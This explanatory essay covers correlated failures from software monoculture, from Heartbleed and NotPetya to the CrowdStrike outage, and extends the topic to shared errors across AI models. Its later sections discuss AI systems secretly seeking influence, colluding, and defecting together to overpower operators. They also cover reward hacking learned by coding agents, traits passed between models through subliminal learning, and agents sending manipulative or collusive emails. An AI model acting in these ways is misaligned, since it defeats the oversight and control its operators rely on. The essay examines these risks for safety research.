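Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, a free library that many programs use to encrypt their connections. One computer can check that another is still connected by sending it a short message, which the other sends back. The sender states the message's length, but OpenSSL did not check that the stated length was correct. An attacker could send a few bytes, claim to have sent 64 kilobytes, and receive whatever lay next to the message in the server's memory, possibly including passwords and encryption keys.

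Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues estimate in *The Matter of Heartbleed* that between 24% and 55% of popular secure websites were vulnerable when the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL became public in April 2014. Apache and Nginx, the main competitors to Microsoft's web server, both relied on OpenSSL, as did many mail servers, databases and more than 70 device models and software packages. A company that ran both Apache and Nginx for safety would have been vulnerable on both. Microsoft's server used different encryption code and was not affected, so a mixture that included it would have helped. Geer had described this danger of shared code in 2004, when he pointed out that nearly everyone's network equipment depended on one ASN.1 compiler.

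All of the 500 most popular sites had fixed the flaw within 48 hours, though 3% of the top million secure sites were still vulnerable almost two months later. The patch could not protect a key that an attacker had already copied, so sites also had to create a new key and replace their certificate, the file that proves to a browser that a key belongs to the site. Of the sites still vulnerable after two days, only 10% replaced their certificates within a month, and one in seven of those kept the old key, which made the replacement useless. Sites with the most thoroughly checked kind of certificate did somewhat better, but *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations* (2014) found that weeks later, 67% of their affected certificates had not been reissued and 88% had not been revoked.

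Log4Shell, disclosed in December 2021, was a flaw in Log4j, a library that Java programs use to record events. If a program recorded text in a certain format, Log4j would treat part of it as an instruction to fetch code from another computer and run it. An attacker could type such text into a login form. Java's memory safety did not help, because the flaw lay in a feature that worked as its programmers had intended. The attack worked on both Windows and Linux.

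The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel set up to study such events, reported in July 2022 that many organizations could not tell which of their products contained Log4j. A buyer who wants two independent products needs to know what each contains, and in 2021 few sellers could provide a list. The Board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer. At the time of the report, it knew of no major attack on critical infrastructure through the flaw, so a very widely shared vulnerability had not led to a catastrophe.

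### Updates that carry the failure

Russian military hackers broke into the Ukrainian company that made the tax program M.E.Doc and planted back doors in its updates. On 27 June 2017 they used these back doors to release the NotPetya malware. Steinberg, Stepan and Neary report in *NotPetya* (2021) that about 80% of Ukrainian businesses used M.E.Doc, and Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva report in *Pirates without Borders* (2020) that the government required companies to use it for tax reporting. The government had therefore helped to create the kind of monoculture that Geer and his co-authors, in 2003, had wanted governments to break up.

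Once inside a company, NotPetya spread through the same Windows flaw as WannaCry. It also used what Birman and Schneider would have called a trust attack, collecting passwords from the memory of each infected machine and using them to log in to others, including fully patched ones.

Maersk, which carried nearly a fifth of the world's shipping, had M.E.Doc on a computer in Odessa. The malware stopped 17 of Maersk's 76 ports and wiped about 150 domain controllers, the servers that decide who may log in to what. Each server held a copy of the others' data, so Maersk had planned to restore any that failed from the rest, but it had no plan for losing them all at once. One copy survived in Ghana because a power cut had disconnected the office during the attack. An employee carried it to Nigeria, and a colleague took it from there to Britain.

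The controller in Ghana survived because it was offline rather than because it ran different software. This supports the reader of Schneier's blog who preferred firewalls between groups of machines to a second operating system. So does the experience of WPP, an advertising group that NotPetya also hit. Crosignani and colleagues put its loss at about $15 million, compared with $300 million for Maersk, and say the damage was limited because WPP had never fully joined its systems together.

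In the SolarWinds attack of 2020, hackers whom the US government linked to Russian intelligence inserted a back door into Orion, a program for managing networks. SolarWinds then signed and released the program, so customers who checked the signature found nothing wrong. Up to 18,000 customers installed the update, and the intruders went further into about 100 companies and nine federal agencies. No patch existed, and customers who had neglected their updates were safer than those who had kept up with them.

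On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike, whose security tool runs deep inside Windows, sent out a faulty file of detection rules, which crashed the computers that loaded it. No attacker was involved. The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines had gone down, less than 1% of all Windows computers, but they included computers at airlines, banks and hospitals. Many could not start up far enough to receive a correction, so staff had to repair them one at a time. Delta Air Lines canceled about 7,000 flights over five days.

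CrowdStrike's customers on Mac and Linux were unaffected. An airline with half its check-in desks on another operating system could have kept boarding passengers, as one would have predicted from the 2003 report.

The update crashed an average of about 109,000 machines a minute, roughly fifteen times the rate at which Slammer infected machines in its first ten minutes. A worm has to search for victims, whereas customers' machines ask for an update and run it with full privileges. Suppose each machine checks for updates at random moments, on average once every *T* minutes. The share that has received the update after *t* minutes is

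*a = 1 − e^(−t/T)*

If *T* is 60 minutes, half the machines have the bad update after 42 minutes. The formula does not include the number of customers, so a bad update reaches the users of a rare product as quickly as those of a popular one. Splitting the market therefore reduces the number of victims but doesn't give anyone more time to react. In the epidemic equation for Code Red, by contrast, a worm spreads more slowly if fewer machines run the vulnerable program.

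Sending updates in stages gives people time to catch a bad one. If CrowdStrike had first sent its faulty file to 1% of the 8.5 million machines that crashed and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed instead. The company adopted staged releases afterward. Staging would have done little against the SolarWinds attack, because the back door stayed inactive for up to two weeks after installation and nobody noticed it for months.

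### Suppliers that customers share without knowing it

Many organizations now depend on companies they have never dealt with. On 20 October 2025, a fault in Amazon's data centers in Virginia disrupted Snapchat, the messaging service Signal and several British banks, some of them for much of the day. Amazon traced the fault to the program that kept a database's internet address up to date. Several copies of this program ran at once to guard against failures, but they helped cause this one. One copy fell behind and replaced new settings with old ones, and another then deleted the old settings as out of date, which left the database with no address.

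Four weeks later, on 18 November, much of the web stopped working for about three hours because of a fault at Cloudflare, which filters and speeds up traffic for a large share of websites. A file used to detect automated visitors had doubled in size, and the program that read it, written in the memory-safe language Rust, stopped when the file exceeded a fixed limit. Cloudflare distributed the file across its whole network every few minutes, so the same check failed everywhere. The competing AI assistants ChatGPT and Claude both became unavailable to many users, so someone who had subscribed to both as a precaution could have lost both at once.

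Crosignani and colleagues measured the cost of such dependence. They studied eight large public companies that NotPetya had hit directly and compared their customers' profits with those of similar firms. By a conservative estimate, the customers lost $7.3 billion, four times what the eight companies reported losing. The losses were concentrated among customers with few alternative suppliers, and affected customers later became more likely to add such suppliers. Eight companies and one attack are a small sample, but this is some of the most direct evidence that having a second supplier reduces losses. It also supports Geer's claim that the owner of a failed system bears only part of the cost.

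### Algorithms that everyone has to share

Two computers can exchange a secret only if both use the same encryption algorithm, so some monoculture in cryptography is unavoidable. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that, while testing unreleased AI models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the mathematics and have always existed, so a second program written by a different team to the same standard would share them.

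The companies did not name the algorithms or publish their methods, and they see no immediate threat to the public. The NSA and two other US agencies had also found no "immediate and widespread threat" in a statement three days earlier. But two laboratories made separate discoveries, which suggests that others can make them too. Similarly, Heartbleed went unnoticed in OpenSSL for two years until Google and the security firm Codenomicon found it independently within two weeks of each other.

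The remedy is to move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses algorithms based on different mathematics and designed to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to move several years from now, but now plan to do so in the first half of 2027. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight large technology companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, support moving everyone to NIST's published standards.

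The move to quantum-resistant encryption will replace one monoculture with another. Anthropic has already found weaknesses in the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of the main replacement standards. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that there is no practical attack, but that Anthropic is "somewhat less confident" in the two standards over the long run. NIST (2026) reviewed the results and remains confident in its standards.

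Using many algorithms at once would not solve the problem. Suppose a website accepts any of four, each with a 10% chance of being broken in the next decade. An attacker who breaks one may be able to steer connections toward it or use it to forge the site's signature. The website is then a weakest-link system, with a 34% chance that at least one of its algorithms is broken. If the site instead divided its messages evenly among the four, one break would expose a quarter of the messages, but it could expose more than a quarter of the passwords, because a password often appears in more than one message. Fewer experts would also study each algorithm, and as Anthropic points out in its statement, people come to trust an algorithm after repeated attempts to break it have failed.

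Combining algorithms in layers works better. If a connection mixes two keys, each exchanged by a different method, an attacker has to break both methods, and the chance of a successful attack falls to 1% if the breaks are independent. Some browsers and websites already do this with an old algorithm and a new one. But once one layer fails, the system depends on the other alone until somebody replaces the broken one.

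People are exposed until that replacement is finished, which might take one organization a month and another five years. Security specialists call the ability to switch quickly crypto-agility. It requires a record of where each algorithm is used, software that can accept a new one, and a plan for equipment that can't be updated. After Heartbleed, many organizations were slow to replace their certificates, even though this only required new keys for the same algorithm, which suggests that they lack crypto-agility.

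Switching also cannot protect messages that an adversary has already recorded. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the NSA warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read later. The NSA's guidance suggests larger versions of existing algorithms, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys, as a stopgap for systems that cannot switch yet.

AI may also catch weak algorithms before the world depends on them. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes an attack by its model Claude Mythos Preview that significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature method that NIST was considering as a standard. The model took about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at this,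 because the world is already choosing new algorithms.

### When flaws become cheap to find

AI has also made ordinary software flaws much easier to find. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview could find and exploit them without human help. In September 2026, OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). OpenAI said it would at first give only trusted testers the model's strongest cybersecurity abilities. A few days earlier, OpenAI and Anthropic had joined Microsoft, Amazon's cloud division and more than 100 others in warning that organizations had only months to prepare for attacks that use AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

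Using several platforms provides less protection when exploits become cheaper to find. Suppose four platforms each run a quarter of a country's computers, an exploit for any of them costs $1 million, and an attacker has $1 million to spend. The attacker can reach a quarter of the computers. If AI cuts the price to $250,000, the attacker can buy exploits for all four platforms and reach every computer. The country would need to divide its computers evenly among sixteen platforms to limit the attacker to a quarter of them again, and no market for operating systems or browsers offers that many. Cowan objected in 2003 that an attacker can defeat two systems with about twice the effort, and that objection is stronger when the effort is small.

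The same tools help defenders. The companies wrote in their open letter that AI was helping to fix "weaknesses that have accumulated for years," according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026). A single platform has the advantage here, because its maker has to find and fix each flaw only once. Suppose each AI scan finds half of a program's remaining flaws, and the industry can run twelve scans. Using all twelve on one platform leaves 1 flaw in 4,096, while splitting them evenly among four platforms leaves 1 in 8 in each platform.

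This calculation overstates how much repeated scans help the single platform, since it assumes that each new scan is equally likely to find whatever the earlier ones missed. Eckhardt and Lee's model of hard inputs suggests otherwise. If the AI cannot detect 1% of flaws, that 1% will remain however often the maker repeats the scan. That is still far fewer than the 13% left in each of the four platforms, but an attacker with a different AI may need only one of the remaining flaws to reach every computer. A maker would therefore do better to scan with several different AI systems than to keep using the same one. Four competing makers might also spend more in total than one would.

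Most victims of Conficker and WannaCry had not installed a patch that already existed. Publishing a patch shows attackers where the flaw is. In 2003 outsiders needed nine days to turn the patch for the flaw Blaster used into a working exploit, and AI is likely to shorten that interval. Owners therefore have good reason to install every update immediately, but doing so leaves no time to notice that an update is faulty or malicious. Waiting a day would have spared CrowdStrike's customers the crash, but waiting a day to install a security patch gives attackers that time to use the flaw.

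## How different are today's AI models from one another?

Scanning software with several AI systems helps only if they miss different flaws. In 2026, coding agents using models from several companies repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment, and many of the agents made the same mistake about circles. Since 2025, researchers have measured shared mistakes across hundreds of models, but they disagree about how much of the overlap comes from the models and how much from the questions.

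### Where the resemblance comes from

Language models learn by predicting text, and their developers draw much of that text from the same public sources. Developers then use similar methods to turn the models into assistants, including further training on people's ratings of the models' answers. If a mistake is common in the text, or if raters everywhere like the same sort of answer, models from companies that never cooperate can develop the same tendency.

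Many developers also train models on the outputs of other models, because human annotations are slow and expensive to collect. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured some of what a model learns from another model's labels. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks, they trained one copy of a larger model on a small model's labels and another copy on the correct answers. On some test questions, the small model was right but the copy trained on correct answers was wrong. The copy trained on the small model's labels got 42% of these questions right, so it had apparently learned things from the small model that it would not have learned otherwise. Models can presumably pick up mistakes the same way.

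Two products may also run on the same underlying model, or on adapted versions of it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared Google's text-unicorn with Writer's Palmyra X v3. Both were wrong on about 22% of the questions in one test, and they gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two models. A company that bought both for safety would have gained almost no protection on those questions. It could not have known this from the labels, much as buyers in 2021 could not tell which products contained Log4j.

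### Algorithmic monoculture

Before today's chatbots existed, Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan studied algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Their mathematical model in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) showed that this can make a group's decisions worse even if the shared algorithm is more accurate than the alternatives and nobody attacks it.

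In one example, two firms hire one person each, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own algorithm or with a shared, more accurate one. If both use the shared algorithm, the second firm hires the second candidate on the same list, so one bad ranking can lead both firms to hire badly. The second firm judges the remaining candidates independently if each firm uses its own algorithm.

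An example with invented numbers shows how this can leave both firms worse off. Suppose three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0 points, and an algorithm can rank them in any of the six possible orders. With a firm's own algorithm, a ranking becomes half as likely for each pair of candidates it puts in the wrong order. With the shared algorithm, it becomes 0.46 times as likely for each wrong pair, so the correct ranking comes up slightly more often. The table gives the average value of the person a firm hires.

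| | Rival uses its own algorithm | Rival uses the shared algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own algorithm | 1.241 | 1.229 |
| Firm uses the shared algorithm | 1.277 | 1.236 |

Each firm gains by choosing the shared algorithm, whatever its rival does. But when both choose it, each gets 1.236 points, under half a percent less than the 1.241 each would get if both kept their own. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that such cases exist, but not that they are common or that the losses are large.

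In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Rishi Bommasani, Kathleen Creel and others worried that every employer might reject the same person because they all used the same algorithm, or algorithms built from the same parts. They called this "outcome homogenization" and proposed a way to measure it. In their experiments on US census data, sharing training data consistently made outcomes more alike, according to Stanford HAI's *HAI Weekly Seminar with Kathleen Creel*.

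Raghavan has since argued that the danger is smaller than many critics suppose. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out that if the number of jobs is fixed, a shared algorithm leaves the same number of people without work as different algorithms would. A candidate who comes second at one firm may be the top candidate still available to the next.

Hedden and Raghavan also simulated hiring from 1,000 candidates, where firms saw each candidate's true value plus a random error. Separate algorithms chose better people than a single shared algorithm of the same accuracy. A shared algorithm that averaged all the separate estimates did better still, because every decision then used all the information. The simulation favored separate algorithms by making their errors fully independent, which real algorithms' errors are not. But Hedden and Raghavan concede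 that building the averaged algorithm may not be practical for anyone. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also found no grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring market it modeled.

Records of real applications are less reassuring. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examined about 4 million applications to 156 employers, all screened by one vendor, pymetrics, whose models scored how applicants played a set of online games. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4% were recommended for rejection from all ten, which is more than chance would produce. When the models were also run on applications that people had never made, an applicant needed 25 applications to bring the risk of rejection everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models had judged independently. By contrast, the largest earlier study of hiring sent 83,000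 applications to 108 big companies and found a pattern of rejections that fitted independent decisions almost exactly.

These results concern recommendations, not who ended up with a job, so they do not refute Hedden and Raghavan. But their argument relies on a fixed number of jobs, so it doesn't carry over to computer security. If one hospital's AI misses an intrusion, the next hospital's AI is no more likely to catch it, and nothing limits how many can fail at once.

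### Counting the mistakes that models share

Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right. Kim and colleagues therefore looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer. They used records from two public rankings of language models, both based on multiple-choice questions.

| Ranking | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer, average pair | Expected from random choice |
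|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Agreeing more often than random choice would predict is only weak evidence that models are alike, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. The differences between pairs of models are more informative. On the Hugging Face questions, having the same developer raised agreement by about 7 percentage points, and having the same basic design raised it by about 8. More accurate models also shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

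Goel and colleagues measured similarity in another way, called chance-adjusted agreement. It compares how often two models agree with how often they would if their errors were independent:

*κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)*

Suppose two models each get 80% of four-choice questions right. If they are independent, both are right on 64% of questions and both pick the same wrong answer on another 1.3% (0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3), so their expected agreement is 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80% of questions, *κ* is (0.8 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or 0.42. A value of 0 means the models agree as often as independent ones would, 1 means they always agree, and a negative value means they agree less often than independent ones would. Goel and colleagues' full version also uses the probability each model gives to every possible answer, not just its first choice.

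Researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. More accurate models had higher chance-adjusted agreement. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and a preliminary check suggested that changing the models' basic design might not be enough to avoid it.

Similarity between models matters for companies that use one AI to check another. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade free-text answers to 8,707 questions without seeing the correct answers. Each judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it, even after the researchers allowed for how accurate those models were. A large Qwen model, from Alibaba, judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a larger Llama model, from Meta, 67% of the time. But the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version of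 the questions, getting 51% right against the small Qwen model's 41%.

Kim and colleagues explain that shared errors produce this effect because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer itself. A judge from another company avoids the worst of the favoritism but still tends to pass the mistakes that both models make.

They also simulated a job market of 20 firms, each interviewing the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. If the firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview (0.75²⁰). When each firm used a language model picked at random from a set of 20, about 20% got none, though some of those applicants may have been poor candidates by any standard. In a related test, firms hired better people when they all used recent models than when each picked a model at random, although the recent models were more alike.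 Better models helped more than extra variety did, as in the study of programming contests, where the best single model beat the best mixed pair.

Multiple-choice tests may exaggerate how similar models are, because they offer only a few wrong answers. But Wenger and Kenett (2025) gave open-ended creative tasks to people and language models, and found that the models' answers were much more alike than the people's. Wu and colleagues (2024) studied a single model and found that its programs varied less than those in its training data. Training on human ratings reduced the variety further, and changing the settings that control randomness did not fix the problem.

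### Are some questions just hard?

Models could share many failures without having anything else in common, because some questions are hard for all of them. Eckhardt and Lee made this argument about separately written programs. Shared difficulty alone can produce high chance-adjusted agreement. Suppose a test has 80 easy questions that every model gets right and 20 hard ones that each model has a 50% chance of failing. Two models that fail independently on the hard questions will each score 90% on average, and both will fail on about 5 of the same questions. Counting only right and wrong, they agree on 90% of questions, compared with the 82% expected by chance from their scores, so their chance-adjusted agreement is 0.44.

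Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, reported a similar pattern in real models. Across 27,842 questions, the median chance-adjusted agreement was 0.498. After Zinner estimated how hard each question was and removed the overlap due to difficulty, the median remaining correlation between failures was −0.018, close to zero. A later panel of ten models answering 1,500 new questions still showed a small positive dependence between model families, of 0.068 (margin of error 0.039 to 0.093).

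Zinner's study is a self-published briefing, and its released data are not detailed enough for outsiders to repeat every analysis. The older records also allowed comparisons for only about 4% of the possible pairs among 395 models. However, *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) found much the same thing, and its code is published. It reanalyzed results from the same two rankings as the study by Kim and colleagues, which Nikhil Garg also worked on. Once the analysis allowed for the difficulty of each question, most of the excess agreement shrank sharply, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

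Goel and colleagues had considered the same explanation in a peer-reviewed study for a leading machine-learning conference in 2025. They mostly dismissed it because they found models only slightly more similar on harder questions. The two studies could both be right, since Goel and colleagues asked why similarity rises with accuracy, while Jo and colleagues asked how much similarity there is to explain.

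Jo and colleagues also showed how the adjustment can hide a real monoculture. When they analyzed only OpenAI's models, which probably share much of their design and training, the models appeared unrelated. Their resemblance emerged as the researchers added models from other companies. The adjustment estimates how hard each question is from the models in the sample, so if they all share a blind spot, it counts the questions in that blind spot as hard. Similarly, 40 random forests, a much simpler kind of prediction program, looked unrelated until the researchers added other kinds of programs.

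The Helm models all came from commercial developers, and Jo and colleagues could not tell whether they were independent or too uniform to reveal their dependence. The Hugging Face collection was more varied. Its models fell into two clusters that seemed to reflect who had made them and what they were built from, rather than which subjects they were good at, and Jo and colleagues concluded that some monoculture was real. In contrast, Zinner found almost no link between who developed a model and which other models it tended to fail with.

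Anyone relying on a second model as a backup needs to know how often both fail, and choosing a remedy requires knowing why. If a question is hard for every possible model, buying from a third company will help little, and it would be better to send the question to a person or a different kind of check. If the models fail because they learned from the same material, a model with different training might succeed. A difficulty estimate based only on AI models cannot distinguish these cases, because a question that confuses all of them may be easy for people.

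### Attacks and motives

All of these measurements use fixed lists of questions, whereas attackers look for whatever input works. There is little current evidence on how often one hostile input defeats models from different makers. In a stress test, Zinner gave models instructions whose meanings conflicted severely, and joint failures became 4.3 times as common (margin of error 3.4 to 5.9). Zinner treats this as evidence that such an input can make models fail together, not as an estimate of how often that would happen in real use. The exact figure deserves little weight because it comes from one self-published test of one kind of input. But the result is what one would expect if low dependence on average does not guarantee low dependence in the worst case, as with the rare inputs that defeated eight of Knight and Leveson's programs at once.

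A milder kind of shared input did less damage. Zinner gave a group of models either the same false evidence or a different false item each. Sharing the evidence modestly increased joint errors in an older group, but the result for a newer group was too uncertain to show a change. Zinner had also predicted that drawing evidence from different sources would separate models' failures more than replacing one model service with another, but the replacement worked better in both tests. Switching models therefore seems to have some value even when the developer's name predicts little about which models fail together, though the replacement also changed other parts of the service.

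Test scores are even weaker evidence of a model's motives, meaning what it tends to pursue when it has a choice. Two models could miss different chemistry questions and still both have learned from human raters to tell people what they want to hear. Conversely, two companies may adapt the same base model but train it differently, so that their products make the same factual mistakes but respond very differently to harmful requests.

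There is some reason to expect different models to have similar motives. Training on instructions and ratings strongly shapes how a model behaves, and the studies by Goel and by Wu both found that models trained this way were more alike. But the studies measured similarity in answers and programs, and nobody can infer a model's aims from either.

Even for comparing what models know, shared mistakes become less useful as the models improve. If two models each get 98% of 1,000 questions right and their errors are independent, they will share only 0.4 mistakes on average, so two or three flawed questions could make them look closely related. To compare motives, researchers have to put models from several makers in situations where a model could gain something by ignoring its instructions, and record what each one does.

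## What changes if the AI itself may act against its operators?

A web server has no aims of its own, and it stops working when a part breaks or somebody attacks it. Some researchers worry that advanced AI systems will learn aims that conflict with their operators' and act on them. Correlated defection would mean many AI systems doing this at about the same time. For the operators, it would be a common-mode failure that the failing systems helped cause.

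### Why many systems might defect together

In *What failure looks like* (2019), AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argues that training could produce AI systems that seek influence for their own ends. Training tries out many patterns of behavior and keeps those that score well. An influence-seeking system would score well because good performance earns it more trust and work. Favoring systems that seem well behaved would not remove it, since seeming well behaved would then be its best way to gain influence. Christiano did not know how often training would produce such systems. He saw some hope because training changes a system gradually, so the system might settle on good behavior before it is sophisticated enough to fake it.

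These systems would be useful for a long time. Their incentives would change once society depended on automation too heavily to recover from a joint failure. Christiano expected that moment to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few automated systems would fail, worsening the crisis and pushing others into conditions unlike those they were trained for. His scenario therefore mixes deliberate defection with ordinary malfunction, and an observer might not be able to tell them apart. He also feared that if people handled the small failures well, they might never see a medium-sized one that prompted them to prepare.

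Holden Karnofsky, another writer on AI risk, argued in 2022 that AI systems could overpower people without being cleverer than them, because there could be so many AIs. Training a model takes far more computing power than running it. By his estimate, the computing power used to train the first human-level model could run several hundred million copies of it for a year, equal in number to 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies might behave well until they could act together. Critics replied that rival companies' AIs would restrain one another. Karnofsky answered that this would not help people if the AIs preferred to cooperate with each other. But he assumed that the AIs would coordinate and considered only what would follow.

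### Why different systems might not collude

Eric Drexler disputes that assumption in a 2022 online forum post and again in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025). He argues that collusion is easiest among a few similar systems that communicate freely, deal with each other repeatedly and can see what the others do. Engineers can make it harder by using many systems with different histories and opposing tasks, limiting their communication and making their decisions one-off. For example, some models could propose plans, others could compete to find faults in them, and people could decide.

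Drexler's conditions include how many systems have to join in. Suppose there are five critics, each with an independent 50% chance of going along with a deception. If one honest critic is enough to expose it, the deception succeeds only when all five join, a chance of about 3%. If any two critics are enough to do the harm, the chance that at least two join is about 81%. If all five are copies of one model and always decide alike, the chance is 50% in both cases. Variety helps in the first case, an all-must-fail system, and hurts in the second.

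This explains an exchange that followed the 2022 version. One reader objected that dictators keep their inner circles small, because in a large circle it is harder to stop a rebel from gathering enough support for a coup. Drexler answered that large conspiracies are fragile because any member can betray them. Both are right, because a coup can succeed without everyone's support but stays secret only if everyone keeps quiet. Another writer accepted the argument for large, carefully designed groups but expected two very capable AIs in an unrestricted debate to collude.

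Drexler claimed that engineers can build systems that resist collusion, not that companies will. AI agents that run on a few popular models and share files and messages all day meet most of his conditions for easy collusion. Drexler could therefore be right about what is possible, and Karnofsky about what businesses will do if nobody plans otherwise.

### What the security defenses assume

Defenses against hackers usually assume that the attacker starts outside the system and has to get in, and that the software itself doesn't choose when to fail. Defenses based on diversity also assume that the attacker must find a flaw in each variant. An AI that acted against its operators would break all three assumptions. It would already have the access its job requires, it might be able to choose when to act, and it could do harm without exploiting any flaw in the software.

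Mixing platforms still has some value, because if one vendor's models defect and the others don't, the others can carry on with their share of the work. But the chance that all the vendors fail together is no longer the product of their separate chances of failure. If four vendors' systems each break down independently on one day in a hundred, all four will be down on one day in 100 million. But if each runs an AI that will defect in the next national emergency, all four will fail on the same day, even if they share no code. A trust attack also becomes easier, because an AI with logins to other vendors' machines doesn't need to break into them.

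Using different models might at least provide a warning, though nobody has tested this. Copies of one model would probably defect under the same conditions, but the conditions would probably vary between different models, so one might defect while people could still respond.

Randomizing memory addresses doesn't change a model's motives, because the model gives the same answers wherever its data is stored. It can still make it harder for an AI to take over another program through a memory flaw. The nearest equivalent for the model itself would be to train several versions from different random starting points, which changes a model's internal details but not what its training rewards.

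Running variants side by side no longer guarantees detection, because nobody knows how to build two models that cannot share the same motives. Comparing their outputs can still expose a model that acts alone, most reliably on tasks where honest answers have to match, such as arithmetic. But two honest models asked to write a report will produce different reports, so a difference there is weak evidence that either model is dishonest.

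An AI that may act against its operators weakens Byzantine fault tolerance less, because the method already allows for faulty machines that send false messages and coordinate with each other. Four replicas that run four vendors' models can tolerate one defecting vendor, but not two. They also need tasks on which honest replicas agree.

Moving-target defense loses most of its value, because an AI that works inside the system learns the new settings as part of its job, and rotating among vendors gives every vendor's model access to the system. Regularly returning each machine to a clean state is still useful because it deletes anything a model has picked up from other agents, but it doesn't remove a motive stored in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

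### Motives learned in training

AI systems could act against their operators together in four ways. Training could give them the same motive, one outside event could trigger them all, they could influence each other through messages, or each could work out the same plan on its own. Buying from different vendors would do much more to prevent some of these than others.

A motive might pass from one model to another through training data. Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a model can pick up another model's traits even from data that seems unrelated to them, and called this subliminal learning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. Researchers tell a "teacher" model to love owls and have it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything but numbers, then train a "student" model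 on the rest. The student often begins to name the owl as its favorite animal. The effect depends heavily on how the student is trained. In one test with a cat-loving teacher, a student chose cats 3% of the time when training could change all its weights freely, and 87% when training could make only very simple changes.

Cloud and colleagues concluded that number lists carry a trait from one model to another only if both started from the same base model. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that a shared base model is not strictly necessary but makes a large difference. Using the small research models Pythia and OLMo, they measured how much more likely a student became to name the teacher's favorite animal, compared with control students trained on numbers from a model with no such preference.

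| What teacher and student had in common | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Same data order, different starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Same design, but neither of these | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

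The effect between unrelated models was typically tiny, but one student gained 61 points despite sharing neither starting weights nor data order with its teacher. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation. A trait corresponds to a direction of change in a model's internal activity, and the part of that direction affecting unrelated data differs from model to model. The effect of a number list therefore depends on the model's internal details, somewhat as the effect of the Morris worm's overlong request depended on the machine's.

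A trait can pass between model families more easily when the training data is ordinary prose than when it is meaningless data. Feng and colleagues report that later studies traced this to faint signs of the trait that people and AI judges can often find in the text. Using another vendor's model would therefore stop most transfer through meaningless data, but not transfer through text whose meaning both models can learn from.

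Different vendors offer even less protection if their training rewards the same bad behavior. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained four open models from Alibaba, Google and Meta on hard programming tasks. An automatic checker rewarded code that passed its tests, but code could pass without solving the task. All four models learned to cheat. This shows that models from different companies can learn the same misconduct without contact with one another. It does not show how often this happens in commercial training, because the researchers had supplied documents or instructions containing the knowledge needed to cheat.

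Dung and Mai (2025) point out that safety methods can also fail together. If every vendor relies on the same few methods, a single situation in which those methods fail could affect every vendor's models.

The little evidence comparing misconduct across vendors suggests that it varies more between versions of one vendor's models than between vendors. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) counted emails containing false claims, manipulation or proposals to collude in a simulated market. The rate ranged from 3.5% to 38.1% across models. The typical spread between versions from one family was 10 percentage points, compared with 2 points between the averages of different families. Some models sent very few emails, so the ranking of models is unreliable. Colluding in a market also differs from turning against one's operator.

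### One trigger for all

A crisis of the kind Christiano described would reach every vendor's systems, so variety would help only if the models reacted to it differently. But a trigger that somebody had secretly planted in one vendor's model would have no effect on other vendors' models unless the same person had tampered with them too.

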